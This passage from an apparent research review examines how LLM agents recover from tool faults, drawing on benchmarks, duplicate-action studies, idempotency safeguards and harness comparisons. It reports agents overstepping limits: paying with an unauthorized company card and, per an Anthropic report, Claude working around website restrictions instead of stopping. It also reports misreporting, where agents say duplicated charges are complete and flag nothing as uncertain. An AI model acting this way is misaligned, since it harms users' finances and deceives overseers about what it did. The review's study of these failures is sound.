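| ToolMaze | At chosen steps of the task | An error or altered data | Only if the fault is transient |
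| Princeton study | About 2% of calls | Almost always an error | Yes, about 98% of the time |

**Fault rate and retries by the harness.** Rabanser and colleagues set a fault rate of 20%, but the automatic retries in their pseudocode let only about a tenth of the faults reach the model. To see how much this matters, take three models' ratios in ToolMaze for an explicit transient fault and treat each as the chance of surviving one fault. The formula for independent faults then predicts these ratios for a task with ten calls:

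| Model | ToolMaze ratio | Predicted at 20% faults, no retries by software | Predicted with the Princeton retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

So even a model that handles faults as badly as Claude did in ToolMaze would score close to the maximum in the Princeton setup. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both studies, and their fault ratios on GAIA were 1.00 and at least 0.95, about what this calculation predicts.

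This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it depends on the pseudocode matching the software that Rabanser and colleagues ran. In their description, however, they write that the agent makes the retries. In AgentCheck, retries by the harness eliminated Llama's failures on timeouts, which is some direct evidence that they can have such a large effect. Running the Princeton tests again with the retries switched off would show whether they had that effect there. The Claude model that withstood a 40% failure rate suggests that some of the ceiling may still reflect real skill.

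The low fault rate also means the Princeton results don't show that models cope better with faults than with rewording. The rewording test changes the instructions in every task, but only about 19% of ten-call tasks would include a fault that reaches the model. When Gupta disrupted 17.5% of calls, faults and rewording did similar amounts of damage.

**Visibility.** Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of the Princeton faults. Only 5% are truncated or incomplete responses, which would reach the model in about one call in a thousand after the retries. Two studies compared visible and less visible faults on the same models, and they provide good evidence that visibility matters. In ToolMaze, silent faults did far more damage than explicit ones, and in ToolRobustBench, average success was 45.5% with disturbed outputs and 68.8% with disturbed runtime feedback. Bench2Robust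 is a partial exception, since its silent faults often changed values that the agent didn't need. A buyer can learn almost nothing from the Princeton fault scores about how a model handles wrong data.

**Duration.** Each fault in the Princeton test affects one call, and the next call to the same tool has the usual 98% chance of working. Permanent faults are much harder for agents to handle. In ToolMaze, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed about half as many tasks when an explicit fault was permanent as when it was transient. Task completion also fell steeply in the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, where nearly all the faults were permanent.

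Capping the ratio at 1 hides any higher value, and is probably part of the reason ten of the 15 GAIA fault ratios are exactly 1.00. But the cap's effect is small. Claude's ToolMaze result is still only 0.64 as a capped ratio. The cap also can't explain why rewording separates the models better than faults do, because Rabanser and colleagues cap both scores.

It is still unclear whether harder tasks make recovery harder. Yang and colleagues found the largest losses on the hardest timetables, but tasks with more gaps also need more calls, which exposes the model to more faults. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between fault ratios and GAIA's three difficulty levels, but so few faults reached the models that the test could easily have missed a link. A fairer test would inject the same number of faults into easy and hard tasks of equal length.

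## Recovery from the agent's own mistakes and from live service errors

Agents also fail when every tool works, for example by picking the wrong leg of a trip. To study such mistakes, as well as errors that live services produce on their own, researchers collect complete runs without injected faults and read the records to find where each run went wrong.

### Finding the first error

To code a run, a person or a language model reads the record, marks the first step where the agent went wrong, labels the mistake and notes what followed. Suppose the flight-booking agent mistakenly picks the return leg in call 1 and notices nothing wrong until call 3 returns a quote above the $150 limit. If it then tells the traveller that the change is too expensive, the visible failure is a refusal, but the first error was in call 1. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judge model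 to find the first failure in such cases, because the last error is only a symptom. It also instructs the judge not to blame the model for a broken tool or a faulty grader, even if the agent then responded clumsily.

Researchers differ on which error counts as the first. *Aegis* (2025) codes each of its 142 failed runs by the first subtask the agent didn't complete, and leaves out mistakes that the agent fixed itself. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first unrecoverable error, according to Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*. Before labelling a suspect step, it has a judge model answer yes/no questions, such as whether the agent already had all the information it needed. Both rules are sensible for debugging, but neither can produce a recovery rate, which requires counting the mistakes that agents fixed, including those in successful runs.

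*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind ToolMaze) has the same problem. The researchers annotated 200 failed runs: 100 from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 50 from GAIA, and 50 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. They sorted errors into memory, reflection, planning, action and system errors, and counted tool failures as system errors. They argue that a single early error often spreads through later decisions until the task fails. That may well be true, but failed runs would show this pattern even if agents fixed most of their early errors, because runs that succeeded after a fix aren't in the sample.

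Even a correctly identified first error may not have caused the failure, because the agent might have failed later for another reason. Testers can check by correcting the suspect step and seeing whether the run then succeeds. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a method, DoVer, that does this. The conference version of the 2025 paper, *AgentDebug*, does part of it. Its software identifies the root error and gives the agent corrective feedback, which raised task success by 26% in relative terms (for example, 40% would become about 50%). But Tian and colleagues found that agents sometimes succeed when given extra rounds without a hint, so only a gain larger than the one from retrying alone would support the diagnosis.

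### Losing the thread in PlanBench-XL

In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 327 simulated retail tasks, each requiring at least five tool calls. For example, an agent might start with a user ID and have to find the status of a refund by first finding the order number and then the return request. The agent can't see all 1,665 tools and has to search for them by describing what it has or what it needs. Only 185 of the tools are reliable. Another 925 are distractors labeled as unreliable in their descriptions, and the rest serve as replacements when the researchers block a tool.

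With no tools blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.06% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 51.90%. Liu and colleagues then classified the failed runs of four models, counting a call as progress if it produced a new value that at least one valid route needed. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Since GPT-5.4 failed 48.1% of the tasks, this happened in about 35% of all its runs.

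Nothing was blocked in these runs, so the 72.4% applies to the agent's own mistakes. Live in the Future's *One Broken Tool, 78% Collapse* quotes the figure correctly but uses it to describe how agents respond to broken tools, without mentioning that nothing was blocked.

Liu and colleagues call the pattern "irrecoverable drift", which is too strong. Every task still had a solution, and the label only means that the agent didn't get back on course. The four models also ended their failed runs in very different ways:

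| Model | Success, nothing blocked | Most common ending of a failed run | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.08% | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% | Keeps searching without finding an answer | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | Says it can't find the answer | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.96% | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 81.7% |

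GPT-5.4 usually gave up even though the prompt stated that every task could be solved. As in ToolMaze, the scores don't distinguish giving up from making up an answer.

Agents don't seem to fail mainly because they give up too soon. In a separate test with blocked tools, the software prompted agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five points.

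In 3.0% of the failures, the agent drifted, made progress again and still failed. This figure doesn't measure how often agents recover, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a low recovery rate. It covers only failed runs, so it excludes any in which the agent drifted, recovered and finished the task.

They also looked for the cause of the drift. Before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward, so it often had trouble choosing a tool rather than finding one. Because 74.1% of the unhelpful calls used a tool from a recent search, they conclude that models favour whatever they found last. This would explain the failures only if helpful calls used recent tools less often. If the share were about the same for helpful calls, using recent tools would be normal behaviour for agents whether or not the call helped.

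The results of the blocked-tool tests, which use planned faults, agree with ToolMaze's. When a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent got a replacement that gave an error, returned nonsense (a refund status of "tuna") or did a different job. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when roughly one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Replacements that failed silently were the most harmful for every model tested. Agents passed the bad value on to a later call in 42.2% of these cases, but they never passed on an error message.

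### Repairing errors in parallel calls

Agents can make several calls at once if none depends on another's result. In the flight-booking task, the agent could look up the booking and search for Thursday flights at the same time, but the quote needs both results. If the search fails, the agent should repeat it and delay the quote, but it has no reason to look up the booking again. It therefore has to work out both what went wrong and which later steps the error affects.

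*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested recovery with 10,626 partly completed tasks that already contained errors, some from real runs and some injected. Each model had to diagnose the situation and write a corrected plan. At the first level, the error was in the most recent round of calls. At the second, errors had spread over several rounds or new ones had occurred.

The scoring covers the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis and the repair, with five items for each. These are first-level results for five of the models, as percentages:

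| Model | Structure | Diagnosis | Repair | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.3 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 | 61.7 | 48.2 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9 | 46.2 | 29.8 | 89.3 |

GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score of any model but was much worse than Claude or DeepSeek at repairing errors. Similarly, agents in RITE often recognized that a value was wrong but still failed the task.

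Guan and colleagues see the gap between task completion and the other scores as evidence that high success rates hide unreliable work. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Only one of the fifteen items depends on whether the new plan finishes the task. Others cover whether the model refers accurately to the previous plan and changes no more than it has to, so a model can lose marks on these and still book the right flight. The scores still seem useful, since the failure rate falls from 10.7% for GPT-4o mini to 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

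Guan and colleagues break the results down by error type for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both models were best at diagnosing bad or missing arguments and worst at diagnosing redundant calls. A bad argument usually breaks one call, while a redundant call wastes time without doing visible harm. Both models also scored fairly low on timeouts, at 44% and 72%, even though timeouts come with an error message. To get full marks, a model had to notice the error and trace its effects on later steps.

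### When earlier mistakes stay in view

An agent's mistakes stay in its conversation history, which the model reads before each new step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing earlier mistakes makes further ones more likely, using an experiment that changed only the history.

The task was simple enough to need no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Most of the seven small open models (four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma3) were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have kept more than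 half of its runs error-free for about 69 turns (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69).

The conversation was also getting longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an error in that total didn't count against it. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of visible mistakes.

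Reasoning removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested for it. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. The thinking models may differ because their training rewards success rather than continuing a pattern, or because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the history. If the second explanation is right, the benefit could shrink in a harness that keeps the earlier reasoning. The study also tested GPT-5 and other leading reasoning models of 2025, but only on how many additions they could do in a single turn, with no earlier mistakes in the history.

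ParaRecover gives some indirect evidence about newer models, because its second level has more errors in the history. From the first level to the second, the average of the three scores fell by 6.7 points for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-4o mini, but by only 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.0 for GPT-5.2. This is consistent with earlier errors affecting newer models less, but second-level tasks also require more repairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those errors.

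The importance of this effect in ordinary agent work is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes in the failed runs that Zhu, Liu and colleagues had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the GAIA failures, 33% of the WebShop failures and 48% of the ALFWorld failures resembled the effect. But an agent may also repeat a useless search because it has no better idea, and distinguishing the two causes would require testing the agent with an altered history.

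Text other than errors can also distract a model. *Aegis* retested a model on some of the operations it had failed, this time without the surrounding conversation, and the model consistently performed them correctly. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that even written lessons from past failures lowered performance when they stayed in the agent's context, because the agent applied them when the failure was absent. Showing a lesson only after a matching failure worked better. Sinha and colleagues also improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns. However, a real agent may need the older turns, and deleting failed calls has drawbacks too.

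### Errors on live servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers, including web search, maps, GitHub, Slack and financial data. The rate limits, temporary errors and mismatches between format versions came from the services themselves, not from injected faults. Some services also returned long results one page at a time, so an agent that overlooked this would work from an incomplete list without seeing an error.

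An agent passes a task if its final answer covers at least 75% of a list of required facts. A judge model assigned one main cause to each failed task, and it labelled 10.3% of about 6,900 failures "failed error recovery". Most of the rest were the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool, stopping too early or combining correct results wrongly. Stopping early accounted for 42.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures but 3.6% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often had all the evidence but drew the wrong answer from it.

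The share of failures due to poor error recovery is a bad basis for comparing models, because it depends on how often they fail for other reasons. Multiplying it by each model's failure rate gives the share of all tasks lost this way:

| Model | Tasks passed | Failed error recovery, share of failures | Failed error recovery, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
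| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks twice as good at error recovery as Claude Opus 4.7 when measured by share of failures, but it does worse when measured by share of all tasks.

Neither column is a recovery rate, since calculating one would require knowing how many runs met an error. Exposure to errors also varies with the model's behaviour. In 40.1% of its failed tasks, o3 Pro never called a tool, so it could not have encountered a service error. A model that sends many requests quickly is likely to hit more rate limits than one that sends a few. The labels are also uncertain, because a judge could label a run "stopped too early" when the agent stopped after a rate limit.

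Live services also change between runs. Bandi and colleagues fixed the server versions, restarted the servers between evaluations and gave every model the same tools, prompts and call limit, with no special retry rules. They couldn't control the outside services that the servers contact. Scattered errors should roughly even out over 1,000 tasks, but an outage during one model's evaluation could affect many tasks at once. Changing the judge model also moved a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, about as much as the gap between first and third place.

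*LiveMCPBench* (2025) gives up some of this realism to make runs repeatable. Its designers started with 5,588 server configurations, removed those that need access keys, and packaged the remaining 70 servers and their tools in a fixed software environment. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out many commercial services that an agent would use at work. Another option would be to record errors from live services and replay them to every model, much as AgentCheck does with faults its designers wrote.

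## Recoveries that repeat an action or overstep a limit

An agent that repeats a failed search loses a little time, but one that repeats a payment, an email or a booking can do real damage. A test that checks only whether the task got done may still count that as a successful recovery.

### Paying twice

Suppose the flight-booking agent has changed the booking and now has to charge the traveller's card:

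1. The agent asks the payment service to charge $140.
2. The service charges the card.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent gets a timeout message.
4. The agent assumes that the charge failed and sends it again.
5. The service treats this as a new request, charges another $140 and confirms it.
6. The agent emails the itinerary and reports that everything is done.

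The traveller has the right flight but has paid $280. A test that checks for the Thursday booking, a $140 charge and an email would pass this run. The same retry would have been correct if the first charge had failed, and the timeout message is the same in both cases.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, recorded a similar case. Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through a simulated version of Venmo, a payment app. The first payment went through but returned a server error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 payment and paid the other seven coworkers. In another, it paid the first coworker again, which emptied the user's balance, so it paid the last coworker from the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven task checks, because the checks covered only who received money and whether each payment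 was $200.

Lia and Dipta gave 16 models server errors that didn't reveal whether an action had gone through. They report that Claude Sonnet 5 duplicated an action in about 29% of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 4% and GPT-6 Astra in 3%. About one in five of all runs with a duplicated action still passed the task's checks.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes two mistakes besides an unnecessary retry that an agent can make when it gets no confirmation of a charge. If the agent assumes that the charge worked, the airline may never get its money. If the agent refunds the charge to be safe, it may refund money that nobody paid. Waiting or asking a person avoids all three mistakes but leaves the task unfinished.

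Their catalogue of eight such problems also includes cases where every call succeeds. In one example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It notices that it has overspent and cancels the trip, but the flight is non-refundable.

### Making a retry safe

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a seat to 14C is idempotent, but charging $140 is not. A service can make the charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent or harness attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. This only works if the retry carries the original key and the same details, and arrives before the service discards the key.

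Without a key, the agent can list the charges on the card and retry only if the $140 charge is missing. But if the first request is still in progress, that charge won't be on the list yet, so the agent will retry and both charges will eventually go through.

| First request | Retry without a key | Retry with the original key | Read back, retry if nothing appears | Stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
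| Failed | One charge | One charge | One charge | No charge |
| Went through | Two charges | One charge | One charge | One charge |
| Still in progress | Two charges | One charge | Two charges if the agent looks too early | One charge |

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that reading back can't always solve the last case. Suppose an agent resends a charge if it can't find the first one after an hour. It has to resend at some point, or it would never finish the task when the first request has failed. But if the first request is only slow and goes through after two hours, the agent sees the same thing during the first hour as it would if the request had failed, so it resends and the customer pays twice. A longer wait makes such duplicates rarer, but it can't rule them out unless the service guarantees a maximum delay.

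Li then tested nine models on simulated billing, email, ticketing and similar services. The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicated action for the eight models that completed the whole test.

| Model | Reading back reveals the outcome | First request still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 |
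| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 |

The figures in the last column have a margin of error of about 15 points, so GPT-6 Astra is clearly better than Claude Opus 5.5 but not clearly better than GPT-6 Sol. When the network delivered one request twice, the agent had no error to notice. Even the strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these runs, and only a key on the original request can prevent such duplicates.

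GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in Li's test than in the one by Lia and Dipta. One reason may be that Li's instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models but only from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones, so the instruction probably explains only part of the difference.

Being able to read a record back sometimes led to more duplicate actions. When the service offered no way to check, the stronger models usually asked a human operator and duplicated 13% of actions. When they could check, they trusted the result and duplicated about 30% of the actions that had no key.

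Keys worked much better. When Li let every service accept them, the agents used them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

Agents can't count on real tools to accept keys, though. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry. MCP lets developers label a tool as idempotent, but the label has no place for a key, and no label covers how to check an outcome or undo an action. About a quarter of the tools had no labels, or 47% excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Some tools may still accept keys or block duplicates internally, but an agent would have to learn this from each tool's documentation.

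### Preventing duplicates and knowing what happened

An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but it doesn't show whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested safeguards for these two problems separately. Xu gave 24 test cases to two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and collected 96 responses. Each response proposed adding an alert, updating a ticket or changing the status of a case. Software then replayed these proposals under faults. The models never saw a fault or chose how to respond to one, so the results only concern the safeguards.

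The ten types of fault were:

- invalid permission for the action;
- a crash after the software had logged its intention to act;
- a crash just before the action;
- a lost or delayed response;
- a crash after the action but before the software had logged its completion;
- a failure to save evidence of the action;
- a failure to complete the log entry;
- a pause or forced stop;
- a repeated request;
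- tampering with the evidence.

The full version of the software had five safeguards. It rejected actions without valid permission, logged each action before sending it, and gave each action a fixed identifier so that the target system could discard repeats. After a crash, it queried the target system to determine what had happened. It also kept sealed evidence of each action. Xu compared the full version with three simpler versions that lacked most of these safeguards, and with versions that each lacked one group of them. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the main counts were identical.

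The table gives the percentage of trials with each problem, among those where Xu could establish what had happened.

| Problem | Simpler versions | Full version | Full version without the log | Full version without the check after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action happened more than once | 58.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action happened but has no final log entry | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Software can't tell whether the action happened | 34 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

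The last column supports the paper's title. The target system still discarded every repeat, but after each crash the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the 300 trials used to test the log's effect, the full version recovered every time and the version without a log recovered in 200. The log's effect on the second row is almost automatic, since a version without a log can't write a final entry. In 200 trials with a crash before the action, neither version ever reported an action as complete when it hadn't happened.

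The 58.5% depends heavily on which actions Xu chose. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update but no status changes, because the target system rejects a change if the case no longer has the expected starting status. Xu also built the safeguards and the target system. The results therefore show what each safeguard can do, but not how often agents duplicate actions in real use.

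The full version left two problems unsolved. When the software failed to save its evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because it does not mark an action complete without evidence. Those actions may already have taken effect, since the software saves the evidence only after sending the action. The full version was also much slower, at 42 actions per second on Linux compared with 319 for the simplest version. Checking permissions added almost no delay. The simplest version carried out all 100 actions that lacked valid permission, while the next simplest blocked all of them and was just as fast.

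### Stopping as a correct result

Suppose the flight-booking agent has no permission to charge the traveller's card but finds a company card in the same profile. If it uses the company card, the traveller gets the flight and the agent passes a test that checks only whether the flight was booked, even though nobody authorized the payment. The agent should instead stop and report the problem.

Agents also overstep limits outside simulated tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did so on real websites, with minimal real-world impact. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

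Scoring only completion rewards this kind of persistence. Suppose half of timed-out charges failed and half went through. If the test requires at least one charge, an agent that always retries scores 100% and one that always stops scores 50%. If the test requires exactly one charge, both score 50%, while an agent that checks whether the charge went through before retrying scores 100%.

A completion score can miss repeated actions. When Li tested four models with software that automatically retried failed calls, all four still completed every task, but the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once fell from 59–79% to 48–51%.

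*AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives agents an ambiguous reply in two versions of each task, one in which the action has taken effect and one in which it hasn't. The two strongest agents each completed 11 of 12 tasks without the ambiguous reply, but only 11 and 12 of 24 with it. An agent that always retries, or never does, would also succeed about half the time. Across all agents, only 60 of the 310 runs with an ambiguous reply included a call to a suitable checking tool before the agent repeated the action. This count is approximate because it is based on tool names.

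Counting only duplicates has the opposite weakness, because an agent can avoid them by never retrying. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore score three things separately: whether a retry was justified, what happened to the records, and whether the agent finished the recovery. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key along with an invalid one and varied the label on the invalid key:

| Label on the invalid key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the invalid key | Left the problem unresolved |
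|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

The first two labels led to no duplicates, so a count of duplicates would miss the 17 extra cases in which Luna failed to use a safe retry. With the third label, a retry with the invalid key does no harm if the original request had failed, so a test that included only that case would count Luna's lucky guess as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key every time, so not every model in the family has this weakness.

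Agents can also stop too soon. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes models that abandon tasks after transient errors. A test should therefore credit stopping only when the agent has no safe way to continue, as in ToolMaze's tasks with no remaining route. When a tool call's outcome is ambiguous, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) recommends that agents continue if the evidence and the tool's guarantees support it, and otherwise record the outcome as unknown or hand the task to someone else.

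### What a test has to record

To catch these harms, a test has to save the final state of every record the agent affected, including those unrelated to the goal. In the flight-booking task, that means all charges, refunds, bookings and messages, and the card used for each payment. The evaluator can then look for changes that the task didn't call for, such as a second $140 charge or a payment from the company card. The evaluator can also use this data to find updates that a tool falsely reported as made.

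Even checking the complete final state can miss a temporary harm. If the agent notices the second charge and refunds it, the balance ends up correct, but the traveller may have been short of money in the meantime. Li therefore graded runs from a log of every action that took effect, including any that the agent later reversed. Li also waited for unfinished requests to complete before grading, because a slow first charge may go through after the agent has reported success.

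A test should also record what the agent tells the user. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The traveller in the example would probably discover the second charge only on the next card statement.

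## Whether the model or the software around it makes the difference

Automatic retries by the harness helped Llama 3.3 recover from timeouts in AgentCheck, but made four models duplicate more actions in Li's tests. Since the retries changed the results without any change to the models, a recovery score reflects both the model and its software, and researchers need a way to separate their effects.

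The usual way to separate the two effects is a crossed design, in which every model attempts the same tasks in every harness, with and without faults. The harness matters if faults lower every model's score by 10 points in one harness and 30 in another, and the model matters if one model loses 10 points in every harness while another loses 30. A third pattern, which statisticians call an interaction, is easy to miss in averages. If model A loses 10 points in the first harness and 30 in the second, and model B does the opposite, both models and both harnesses show an average loss of 20 points, even though the wrong pairing loses 20 points more than the right one.

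Exposing every pair to the same faults is difficult, because a harness that makes more calls will usually meet more of them.

### Two model sizes in three harnesses

Iannillo and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses. One harness, from a benchmark called MCP-Bench, has the model plan a batch of tool calls, runs them, and then prompts it for a new plan. The other two, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain, let the model call tools until it writes an answer without a tool call. Each combination of model and harness attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: a direct connection to the tools, a connection through the fault-injection software with no faults, and the same connection with faults. This gave 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults.

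When an agent makes its first tool call, the software draws one of 18 combinations of fault and duration, with probabilities that match the mix in the 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP repositories. The most likely combination, at 66%, is a permanent explicit error. Permanent faults make up about 91% of the mix, but bug reports over-represent them. Iannillo and colleagues say that the shape of the mix fits an older study of NASA space missions, but only 61% of the software faults in that study were reproducible.

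Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model finished fewer runs than the smaller one (91.1% against 95.6%), but its finished answers scored higher (3.68 against 3.26). If unfinished runs count as zero, the averages are about 3.4 for the larger model and 3.1 for the smaller. The researchers found no sign that the larger model kept a bigger share of its normal score. They estimated the difference in that share at −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37.

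Their title says that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance", which is more than this experiment can show. The interval is very wide, given that the models kept only about 0.40 of their normal score. Both models also come from one family, and both averaged between 8.1 and 8.4 in completed runs without faults, so a sixfold increase in size made little difference on these tasks even when nothing failed.

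A bigger problem is that the agents often had no way to recover. Each fault applied to every tool in the task, so once the software drew a permanent error, all later calls failed. Permanent errors and permanent hangs account for about 73% of the draws, and in those runs no tool ever returned a result. The right response was to stop and tell the user, but the judge model gave little credit for that. One agent reported that it couldn't use a map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure.

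Scores when tools are faulty largely reflect how well a model can answer from memory. They fell by only 19% on a unit-conversion task, but by 97% on one that needed live data on video games. A model that was better at finding another way to do the task would have had little chance to show it.

The harness had a slightly clearer effect on scores. The extra loss of about 0.9 points with the MCP-Bench harness, compared with LangChain, has a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.86, and a similar extra loss with the Agents SDK could be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The effect on behaviour was much more obvious. This table gives what agents did right after a faulty call, in percent:

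| Harness | Called another tool | Called the same tool | Made no more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 68 | 21 | 11 |
| LangChain | 33 | 24 | 44 |
| Agents SDK | 33 | 18 | 49 |

The same two models produced all three rows. The MCP-Bench harness prompts the model for a new list of tool calls every round, which encourages it to try something else. In the other two harnesses, the model ends the run simply by writing text. Trying another tool was useless in most of these runs, but it would be the right response in a ToolMaze task with a working substitute, so the harnesses might well rank differently there.

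### When the model's own replies fail

*Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of the 2026 fault-injection tool AgentChaos, covers faults in the connection between the agent's software and the model. The tool intercepts the model's replies and replaces them with server errors, timeouts, empty messages, garbled text or text in the wrong format, or cuts them to 30% of their length. In the booking task, the model might write a complete request to change the flight, but the agent's software would receive only the start of it.

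The project ran several agent systems with four models. MapCoder uses a fixed pipeline, MAD has agents debate, AutoGen has them converse, and EvoMAC revises its agents' work over several rounds. The table shows how many percentage points each system lost on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, averaged over the fault settings.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
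| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed 1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

The project page's own figures contradict its claim that the order of the systems is "identical across all 4 backbone LLMs", from which it concludes that architecture, not the model's capability, determines robustness. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude, MAD with GPT-5.2 and Seed, and AutoGen with DeepSeek. With each model except Claude, EvoMAC loses more than both MAD and AutoGen. Only MapCoder, the weakest, keeps its place with all four models.

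The claim that architecture matters more also depends on MapCoder. Averaged over the four models, MapCoder loses 47.8 points, while the other three systems lose between 19.1 and 20.6. Without MapCoder, the system averages differ by at most 1.5 points and the model averages by at most 3.4. These differences are small, and the page gives no margins of error, so neither factor clearly matters among those three systems.

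This kind of fault also favours the conclusion that software matters, because a model can't react to the loss of its own reply and only the harness can ask for it again. Replies that were cut short are a partial exception, since a later call to the model may include the damaged text. They did the most harm of any fault type and were hard to diagnose, with AgentChaos reporting a diagnosis accuracy of 4.3%. When every model call had a fault, the gap between the systems disappeared.

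### Letting the software choose the response

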